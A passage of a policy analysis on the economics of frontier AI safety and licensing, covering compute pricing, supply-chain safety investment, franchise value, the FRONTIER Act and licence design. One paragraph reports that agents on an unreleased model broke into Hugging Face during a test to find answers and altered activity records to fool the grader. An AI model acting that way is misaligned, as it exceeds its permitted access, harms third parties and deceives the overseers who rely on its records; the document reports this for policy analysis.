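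The result also depends on the prize for winning being fixed. A real developer earns more from a better model even without rivals, so it might keep using its cheap compute to improve capability, as Vipra and Korinek feared.

When any developer can cause a disaster and safety gets much harder as performance rises, a discount does less damage if it goes to the more productive developer, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on the leader. If safety gets harder very steeply (very high θ), it is better to give no discount. Helping the more safety-conscious developer can backfire by making a reckless rival cut corners to keep up. It reliably helps only when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and the winner of the race is the only developer that can cause a disaster.

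Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computing the outcome for many combinations of parameter values, so the claims describe patterns in the model's results and are not proven. The model fixes the number of developers, so it can't show what happens if expensive compute drives the smaller ones out. It also leaves out harm to outsiders. Even where more expensive compute raises safety, nothing in the model ensures that safety rises enough.

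### Who pays for safety in a supply chain?

Many people use frontier models through another company's product, and that company can also invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Events happen in this order:

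1. The developer enters the market and decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A firm's cost per unit of output, before the fee, is:

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^g

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own. The parameter b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and g is how quickly training prevents them.

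Each firm has a target for total safety and adds whatever the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 and the developer supplies 40, the firm adds 60.

The developer may invest too little because it pays for all the safety work but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $90 million of safety training would save each of three agencies $40 million, or $120 million in total. If bargaining gives the developer half of those savings, it would collect $60 million and end up with a $30 million loss, so it doesn't do the work. The agencies would be willing to pay for it together, but each negotiates separately, and only after the developer has decided.

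Competition among the agencies, by contrast, encourages investment in safety, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But competition also reduces each agency's profit, which lowers the return on any improvement. In Tsoy's results, adding firms lowers total safety investment in a small market but raises it in a large one, because the developer's work then benefits many customers at once.

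Tsoy compares several policies, assuming that the regulator can enforce them perfectly:

| Policy | Effect on total safety investment | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum level for the finished service | None if firms already meet it; otherwise raises it | Firms may stop using AI |
| Audited minimum for the developer's model | Raises it only if the developer's work alone exceeds the firms' target | The developer may leave the market |
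| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidy to the firms | Raises it while firms are adding their own training | Public money |
| Subsidy to the developer | Raises it once firms have stopped adding their own | Public money |

If an auditor makes the developer increase its contribution from 40 to 70, the agencies cut theirs from 60 to 30 and the total stays at 100. The rule may still save money, since the developer does once what each agency would otherwise do separately. But the auditor would have to require more than 100 to make the chatbots safer. None of these policies reduces total investment in Tsoy's model, whereas in an earlier model a weak standard can backfire.

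Dividing existing legal liability between the developer and the firms changes only the fees, because the developer passes its share on to the firms. New liability encourages investment by making accidents cost more, but discourages it by reducing what the business earns.

Tsoy argues that adding rival developers would reduce fees and leave safety investment about the same. That seems optimistic, because a developer in the model invests more when more firms share the benefit, and competition would divide those firms among several developers.

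The model covers frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as developers add training data. It leaves out catastrophic risk. It also assumes that accidents hurt the firms, through fines or damage to their reputation. If accidents hurt only outsiders and led to no fines, b would be zero and neither the developer nor the firms would pay for any extra safety training.

### What a developer has to lose

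Banking regulators have long faced a similar problem, because a bank that gambles with its depositors' money keeps the winnings and leaves much of the loss to others. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, explain restraint partly by franchise value, the future profit that a firm loses if it fails or loses its licence. In simplified form, the bank behaves prudently if:

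immediate gain from gambling < extra chance of failure × franchise value

Competition for deposits raises the interest banks pay, which lowers their future profits and so makes gambling more attractive. Requiring owners to put up more of their own money helps, but it is costly and also reduces future profits. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz therefore favoured combining this requirement with a ceiling on deposit interest rates.

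Suppose that skimping on safety saves a frontier developer $200 million and carries a 10% chance of an accident that ends the business. Skimping then pays only if the business is worth less than $2 billion in future profit. The expected loss from an accident is $500 million for a business worth $5 billion, but only $100 million for one worth $1 billion.

A price cap that reduced the value of the business from $5 billion to $1 billion would therefore remove the developer's reason to be careful, but a cap that reduced it to $3 billion would not. Strong competition can have the same effect as a tight cap. The ceiling on deposit rates was also a price control, but it protected banks' profits by limiting what they paid, whereas a cap on what a developer charges reduces its profits.

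Franchise value is an incomplete safeguard. If skimping saved $600 million, even the developer with the $5 billion business would take the risk, whether an accident would do $1 billion or $100 billion of harm to outsiders. Franchise value also deters skimping less if the developer could keep its business after an accident. If only one accident in five destroyed the business, the chance of losing the $5 billion would be 2%, the expected loss would be $100 million, and skimping would be profitable again.

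Large profits make the leader cautious, but they also reward challengers for racing. A challenger with no business to lose might raise its chance of taking the leader's position by five percentage points if it skipped some tests. That increase is worth $50 million if the position is worth $1 billion, and $250 million if it is worth $5 billion.

The leader then has to weigh accidents against the risk of being overtaken. Let S be the saving from skimping, V the value of the business, l the extra chance of losing it in an accident, and g the extra chance of losing it to a rival if the developer takes the time to be careful. Skimping pays if:

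S + gV > lV

With S at $200 million, l at 10% and g at 5%, the business must be worth at least $4 billion to keep the developer careful, compared with $2 billion if g were zero. If g is 10% or more, no amount of profit is enough, because a more valuable business is also more worth protecting from rivals. So franchise value encourages care most when a developer has a secure lead. The theory fits banks better than frontier developers, because a bank that makes one fewer risky loan rarely loses its whole business to a rival.

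*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a related result from a two-player race model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. As the winner's advantage grows, there are fewer circumstances in which it makes sense for both sides to hold back.

### Airlines and nuclear plants

Airlines offer some evidence on whether profit makes companies safer. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Lower profits were associated with higher rates of accidents and other safety incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance or training, as franchise value theory predicts. Bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents, so the relationship doesn't prove that a price cap would cause crashes. The United States deregulated fares in 1978, and the industry's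 accident rate kept falling as competition increased.

Comparing AI companies to airlines has become popular. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. But most of the people at risk in a plane crash are customers and crew, who know about crashes and can avoid an airline that has had one. A developer whose model helped someone attack a hospital might keep all of its customers, because the people harmed may not be among them.

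Nuclear power is closer in this respect, because a serious accident would hurt many people who live nearby. After US states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept what they saved, so critics expected them to neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Safety didn't get worse at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved.

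One likely reason is that a reactor costs almost as much to own when it is shut down as when it is running. An owner selling at market prices loses revenue whenever a fault stops the plant, and the maintenance that prevents these shutdowns also prevents some accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept licensing and inspecting every reactor, whoever owned it.

This gives some support to leaving prices free and regulating safety separately. But the study measured fairly common events, because meltdowns are too rare to compare. Reactor owners also weren't racing their competitors to build a more powerful reactor. In frontier AI, reliability and safety are less likely to go together, because criminals may also use a model that runs without interruption.

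### Competitive pressure in 2026

During an internal test in July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says the agents communicated through a shared software repository, attacked the platform because they expected to find answers to the test there, and altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found more incidents and say OpenAI had known about them and kept them quiet.

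In September, current and former researchers at frontier developers blamed competition for safety risks. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Jon Benton, who had also recently left Anthropic, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people want) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Tribune's *'No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise'* reports that he said OpenAI would hold back on its own where necessary, but that "broader interventions are required".

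On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and worsen the risks. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed slowing down (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing to 2027, citing safety.

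These statements are good evidence that senior people feel competitive pressure and doubt that one company can relieve it by slowing down alone. They come from rivals who seldom agree, and some come from employees who quit their jobs. The statements are much weaker evidence that competition caused the incidents. No monopolist was running similar tests that we could compare with OpenAI's, and a monopolist could also have misjudged how well it had contained its agents.

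The insiders don't entirely agree on the cause. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but said the company was trying its best and still had no plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. If safety lags because nobody knows how to achieve it, reducing competition would give researchers more time but would not by itself solve the problem. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, a developer can end up with an unsafe system because it spends too little on safety or because θ is high, and an accident alone would not show which was the cause.

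The executives also have their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is harmful but points out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative argues that a coordinated slowdown would create a cartel and protect established developers from newcomers. President Trump drew a different conclusion from the same suspicion, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The executives may still be right about competition, but their self-interest makes their actions more informative than their statements. Postponing a share sale is costly for a company that needs money, while endorsing a slowdown that would also bind its competitors requires much less sacrifice.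 The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it is unclear whether competition law would allow such an agreement.

Even if licensing left only one American developer, some of the competitive pressure would remain because China would still be a rival. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

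Competition may also help safety in ways that accidents don't reveal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which developers copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But the evidence is one executive's account of his own company. Amodei also concedes that a developer has more of this influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

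A regulator could learn more from the developers' internal records than from their public statements. If testing gets shorter or safety teams lose computing power in the weeks after a rival releases a better model, competition is probably making that developer less careful. If neither happens, its accidents more likely have another cause.

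## What should a licence to train frontier models require?

A regulator can demand a developer's internal records only if the law covers that developer. Whoever drafts a licence therefore has to decide which companies need one, and at what point, before deciding what to require of them.

### What should trigger the duty?

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is:

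training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Training a model with a trillion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about that many. A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

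*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues, however, that compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A hundred small models working together may also be more dangerous than one big one. It also isn't obvious which operations to count, since a developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run halfway through, or let a model keep learning after release. Each rule about what counts gives developers a way to stay just under the threshold.

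The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. But officials can only raise the compute threshold, not lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in two years with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would not cover the new model.

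A capability trigger would target the danger directly, for example by covering any model that can break into well-defended computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about how to measure such properties, which may also emerge partway through training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them. Capability is more useful for deciding how strictly to regulate a company that the law already covers.

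Revenue is a good test of who needs an economic licence, because market power shows up in sales, but a poor test of who needs a safety licence. The FRONTIER Act puts its heavier duties on "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. A start-up that had raised billions, trained a model above the threshold and kept it for its own research would have to report serious incidents, but not publish a safety plan or hire a verifier.

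Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on research spending. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and officials without technical training can follow it. A spending threshold also leaves out small companies, which is why Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supports tying coverage to research investment. A developer might split itself into several companies to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

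The larger gap is the fast follower. In the earlier example, a follower matched a $5 billion model for $0.5 billion, half of the spending trigger. The triggers treat four invented cases quite differently:

| Case | More than 10^26 operations | More than $1 billion a year | Outside verification under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leader with $30 billion a year in revenue and $12 billion in research spending trains its largest model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
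| The same leader trains a separate small model with 10^25 operations | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| A start-up spends $2 billion a year, sells nothing and trains above 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| A follower spends $0.5 billion and trains with 3 × 10^25 operations | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An either/or trigger would work better than any of these columns. A company would need a licence if it spent more than $1 billion a year or trained above a compute threshold that the regulator could raise or lower. This trigger would still miss the follower until the regulator lowered the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach won't be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies, and say they have no very good answer for that case beyond investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

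### Before training, before release or both?

Licensing models at release lets the regulator test a finished model. But a release licence would have come too late to prevent the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. It would also come too late if a model were stolen before release, and it would never apply to a developer that uses its best system only in its own research.

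Permission to train should depend on precautions that the regulator can check before training starts, such as whether the data centre is secure, whether the developer can contain the model during tests, and who has authority to stop the run. It should not depend on a forecast of the model's capabilities, which would be a guess because there is no model to test yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that some capabilities may be indeterminate until training ends.

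American nuclear reactors traditionally needed a construction permit and then a separate operating licence. A frontier developer could similarly need a licence before its first covered training run. It would then have to test the model at agreed points during the run, and again before using it internally or selling it. If the model crossed a danger threshold in a test, the developer would have to pause until it had put the matching safeguards in place.

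The drawback is delay, since a 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead if rivals faced no wait. The US government has tried a shorter period. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In the same month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models off the public market, then lifted the controls a few weeks later. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. So the government can stop a model even without a licence system, but the developer then has no published conditions to meet and can't easily tell what would get the model back on sale.

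### The company or each model?

Licensing each model requires a definition of a new model, which is hard to write because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to new tools. If a developer made 20 significant updates a year and each needed a 30-day review, that one company would need 600 days of reviews a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drugs, because drugs rarely change once they leave the factory, while a failure of a bank's internal controls can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

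Some dangers also don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training technique. Two models could each pass a review but be dangerous when working together, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and the other is a weak agent with a good deal of it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered developer should report regularly on new capabilities and the precautions it has taken. It would also report any major decision it makes between those reports, whether it calls the decision a new model, an update or a change in training, so nobody would have to define where one model ends and the next begins.

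A company licence handles most decisions, but not irreversible ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the values of its parameters), it can't get the copies back, and suspending its licence the next day would not undo the release. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a change that may call for a new risk assessment. A licence could go further and require specific approval for releasing weights, while leaving routine updates to the developer.

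### Quality conditions

Customers with ordinary needs can already choose among many suppliers, so the most useful licence conditions on quality are those that help them compare products and switch suppliers.

| Condition | What a regulator can measure | How a developer could comply only on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Whether outsiders get the published test results when they test the model that customers actually use | By reporting only flattering tests, or publishing so much that nobody can find the weak points |
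| Reliability | Outages, response times and success rates on undisclosed tasks, using ordinary accounts | By tuning the model to tasks it expects, or reporting an average that hides failures at busy times |
| Privacy | Who opened stored data, and whether marked test records are gone by the promised date | By writing a strict policy that its own staff and contractors ignore |
| Interoperability | How long a customer needs to move its files and software to another supplier, and at what cost | By offering a download that no other supplier can read |

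In the privacy test, an inspector signs up as a customer, enters invented personal details, asks the developer to delete them, and later searches the developer's systems for them. This catches a failure to delete the details, but can't prove that no employee copied other data.

A licence that requires interoperability can't make switching between developers free. A customer can take away the examples it used to fine-tune a model, but fine-tuning changes the developer's own parameters, and those changes don't work in a competitor's model. The customer has to pay for the fine-tuning again. A licence can still require developers to hand over the examples promptly and to document their interfaces. If a regulator went further and prescribed a single interface for everyone, it might hold back products that need a different one.

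### Safety conditions

| Condition | What a regulator can measure | How a developer could comply only on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Whether hired attackers can reach the weights, and how quickly staff notice | By collecting certificates for systems that don't hold the weights |
| Risk assessment | Whether the developer set danger thresholds before testing and acted when a model crossed them | By setting thresholds so high or so vague that no model crosses them |
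| Outside testing | Days of access, which versions the testers saw, and whether they could publish | By providing a weaker version, or the right version for too short a time |
| Incident reports | Hours between discovery and report, checked against victims and whistleblowers | By defining incidents narrowly, or not looking for them |
| Power to halt | How long a complete shutdown takes in an unannounced drill | By writing a procedure that nobody has tried |
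| Safety research | Share of computing power, from the logs of the chips | By relabelling ordinary product work as safety |

Risk assessment is the clearest example of why the wording matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, subject to minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. An annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed that framework, so a developer with an undemanding one could pass every year. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation also judges, at least every six months, whether the framework is adequate. The bill gives the verifier access to unredacted records and requires it to report any material limit on what it could see, so a developer can't quietly withhold information. But the developer chooses the verifier, and will presumably prefer an agreeable one.

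What a developer must report depends on how the rules define an incident. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes "loss of control" of a model, but it doesn't define loss of control. The July break-in would probably count, but a developer could argue that its agents had only done what the test asked of them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. A regulator should therefore collect reports from victims as well as developers. If a developer reports nothing for a year, it may have been careful or its monitoring may be poor.

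Power to halt can mean the developer's own ability to shut a system down, which a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require for the most powerful systems. It can also mean the government's power to order a shutdown. The developer's ability is of little use if nobody has practised a shutdown, and neither power can stop people from running a model whose weights are already public.

A required share of spending on safety research would borrow from banking. International rules require banks to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, of at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The equivalent for a developer would be:

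computing power used for safety research ÷ all computing power used for research and training ≥ minimum share

Based on the Tom's Hardware estimate, a 10% rule would have required Anthropic to spend about $0.6 billion on safety work in the first half of 2026.

The economic case for such a rule is stronger than the case for raising chip prices, which improves safety in Jensen and colleagues' model only if safety gets much harder as performance improves (a high θ). With the earlier numbers, if a developer keeps its total computing power the same but raises the share used for safety from 5% to 10%, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to about 93%, whether θ is 0.5 or 1.5. This is because more computing power goes into safety and slightly less into performance, and both changes reduce the risk.

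That assumes the money goes on real safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could relabel hundreds of millions of dollars of product development as safety work without changing what it does. The comparison with banks also fails in an important way, because a bank's capital is still there to absorb losses after a mistake, whereas research money is gone whether or not the research succeeded. At first, it would probably be more useful to make developers report the share spent on safety under fixed definitions, so that a regulator can see whether it falls after a rival's release.

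### How a weak minimum standard can lower safety

It seems obvious that a minimum standard can't do harm if it is set slightly below what companies already achieve. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that it can. Their model has one developer and one adapter, a company that turns the developer's model into a specialised product such as a medical assistant. Events happen in this order:

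1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue, with a share δ for the developer.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level of β0, at a cost of c0 × β0².
4. The adapter raises safety to β1, at a cost of c1 × (β1 − β0)², or drops out, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. Customers pay r × β1, so a safer product earns more.

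The profits are:

developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

adapter: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

If c0, c1 and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation each company gets half of the revenue from extra safety. Each therefore adds safety until the next unit costs it 0.5, which happens at 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

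Now the regulator requires adapters to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the adapter has to supply all 0.49, at a cost of 0.2401. The adapter's half of the revenue is 0.245, so it barely stays in business. The developer also gets 0.245 and has no costs, so it makes more than the 0.1875 it made before. The developer therefore stops working on safety, and the finished product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

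Other minimums, with the same equal division, give these results:

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for adapter | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
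| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Any minimum for the adapter between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to some extent. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it carries on as before.

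In their own worked example, Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their joint profit. The developer then takes about 88%, each company adds 0.245, and safety still falls to 0.49. They also prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, there is always a minimum for the adapter, a little below the unregulated level, that lowers safety.

The last row of the table is more encouraging because strict minimums for both companies double safety and leave both earning more than they did without regulation. Each company already wanted the other to do more, but neither could rely on a promise until the law made it binding. The higher earnings give companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

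The important detail for a licence is who must meet the minimum safety standard. The proof concerns a standard for adapters alone, which is roughly what a government gets if it regulates the uses of AI but not its developers. A minimum for the developer raises safety in the table, and in an example with three adapters it raised safety slightly for all of them. The gain depends on adapters not reducing their own safety efforts in response, but in Tsoy's model they do.

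The model's assumptions limit where its result applies. The first is that customers pay more for safety, which fits a chatbot's mistakes better than harm to people who aren't customers. The model also has a regulator that enforces every minimum standard perfectly, and an adapter that can add safety but never remove it. In practice, fine-tuning can remove a developer's safeguards. Some safety work also can't be passed from one company to the other. For example, a medical software company can't protect the developer's weights from theft. The model is a good reason not to leave safety to adapters, but a weak reason to oppose minimum standards for frontier developers.

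### Can officials set standards for products they can't foresee?

Goldstein and Salib object to utility regulation partly because nobody can forecast which AI products will be good. That is a strong objection to product specifications. An official writing a quality standard for chatbots in early 2024 might have required fast answers, and o1 would have failed because it reasons before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar objection to rules for particular uses, which they fear would write today's assumptions into law.

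Officials can set most minimum safety standards without knowing what a model will be good for. For example, they can require the developer to keep thieves from copying the model, make sure somebody can switch it off, and report any break-in within three days. Those requirements would have made as much sense for the models of 2024 as for those of 2026.

The objection has more force when a standard prescribes a method. Officials who required a particular test would be relying on it to still detect danger in two years. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this risk by letting verifiers propose their own methods, and it requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of independent verification for AI, supports the bill largely for this reason.

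But the same bill reintroduces the problem in its main test, which accepts risk mitigation if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A verifier therefore has to estimate how good the product will be, which Goldstein and Salib say nobody can do. The test also tolerates more danger from more useful models. Suppose model A has expected benefits of $2 billion and a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, while model B has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 10% chance of the same harm. The expected harm is $1 billion for A and $10 billion for B, so both pass, though B is ten times as likely to cause the catastrophe. The people who benefit may also not be the ones harmed.

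If a licence set a ceiling on risk alone, verifiers would not have to forecast benefits. They would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is hard, but they would be estimating one unknown quantity instead of two.

### Which proposals amount to a licence?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed the charter plan, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) gives its terms. The main American proposals and the European Union's AI Act compare as follows.

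| Text and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop | Price terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act: in House committees, under revision | 10^26 operations, with more duties at higher revenue and spending | Safety framework, audits, outside verification, incident reports | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days, if catastrophic risk is imminent | None |
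| Anthropic's draft: a company proposal | Development of frontier models | Testing, reporting and outside evaluators | Government has to go to court | None that Baker Botts reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: introduced in September 2025, not law | 10^26 operations | Take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, data or weights on request | Developers that don't take part may not release the model | None |
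| EU AI Act: duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Presumed at 10^25 operations; the European Commission can add other models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Jayapal's charter plan: a framework | AI companies; Congress itself approves those worth $1 billion or more | Ten-year renewable charter, and testing in isolated government facilities before release | Federal inspectors can order an emergency shutdown | None that Broadband Breakfast reports |

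A licence makes an activity unlawful without permission, which somebody can refuse or withdraw. Jayapal's charter fits that description, although it licenses the company and not the training run. The government authorisation bill that Tom's Guide described also fits, and is the closest to a licence to train.

The FRONTIER Act registers large developers rather than licensing them. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without paying a fee and having a current disclosure statement. But the statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials have no grounds to reject one that is complete and truthful. The bill licenses only the verifiers.

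The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but not to pass them. MeriTalk describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would also send advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and oversight. In Europe, a developer must tell the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The EU law still gives regulators broader power to act afterwards than the FRONTIER Act does, because it doesn't require a catastrophe to be imminent.

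As far as their terms are known, none of these texts sets a price, so none contains a real equivalent of the economic licence that Vipra and Korinek imagined. The closest is Jayapal's rule that a company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. This rule is more like the 1906 railway law than a price control.

California's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York imposes similar disclosure and reporting duties, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties in these areas. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that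 its limits on state law made it harmful on balance.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, this time with Democratic majorities in both houses.

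The bill's verification rules have a serious gap that needs fixing, because they don't require a developer to correct a weakness that a verifier finds. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the developer doesn't correct the weakness, the government can use its emergency power only when catastrophic risk is imminent. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An attack on a hospital that killed ten patients would fall below that threshold. Fathom, though a supporter, asked for tools that the government could use earlier.

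On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the full text was still unpublished at the end of November. The power to order corrections would matter more than renaming registration as licensing, because a regulator could use it to enforce most of the safety conditions without approving each training run. A licensing regulator that lacked this power could be unable to get a known weakness fixed.

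## Who should be able to get a licence, and would licensing protect incumbents?

The law has to settle whether to limit the number of licensees, as well as what powers the regulator has over them. Under open licensing, any company that meets the standard gets a licence, just as any UK airport that meets the safety requirements gets an aerodrome certificate. Under a cap, the government issues a fixed number of licences and turns away later applicants even if they meet the standard.

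### What a cap would save, and what it would lose

Suppose again that training costs each developer $5 billion, serving costs $2 a unit and customers want 5 billion units. With four developers, the industry spends $30 billion, or $6 a unit. With two, it spends $20 billion, or $4 a unit, so capping licences at two saves $10 billion. But customers benefit only if the two licensees lower their prices, and they have little reason to do so if they know no third company can enter. If they kept charging $6 a unit, the whole $10 billion would go to them.

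A cap would also make supervision easier, because inspectors could get to know each developer well, and it would leave thieves fewer places to steal a model from. If each developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident is 7.8% with four developers and 4% with two. However, the remaining two would take over the others' customers and chips. If that raised each one's risk to 4%, the chance of at least one accident would again be 7.8%.

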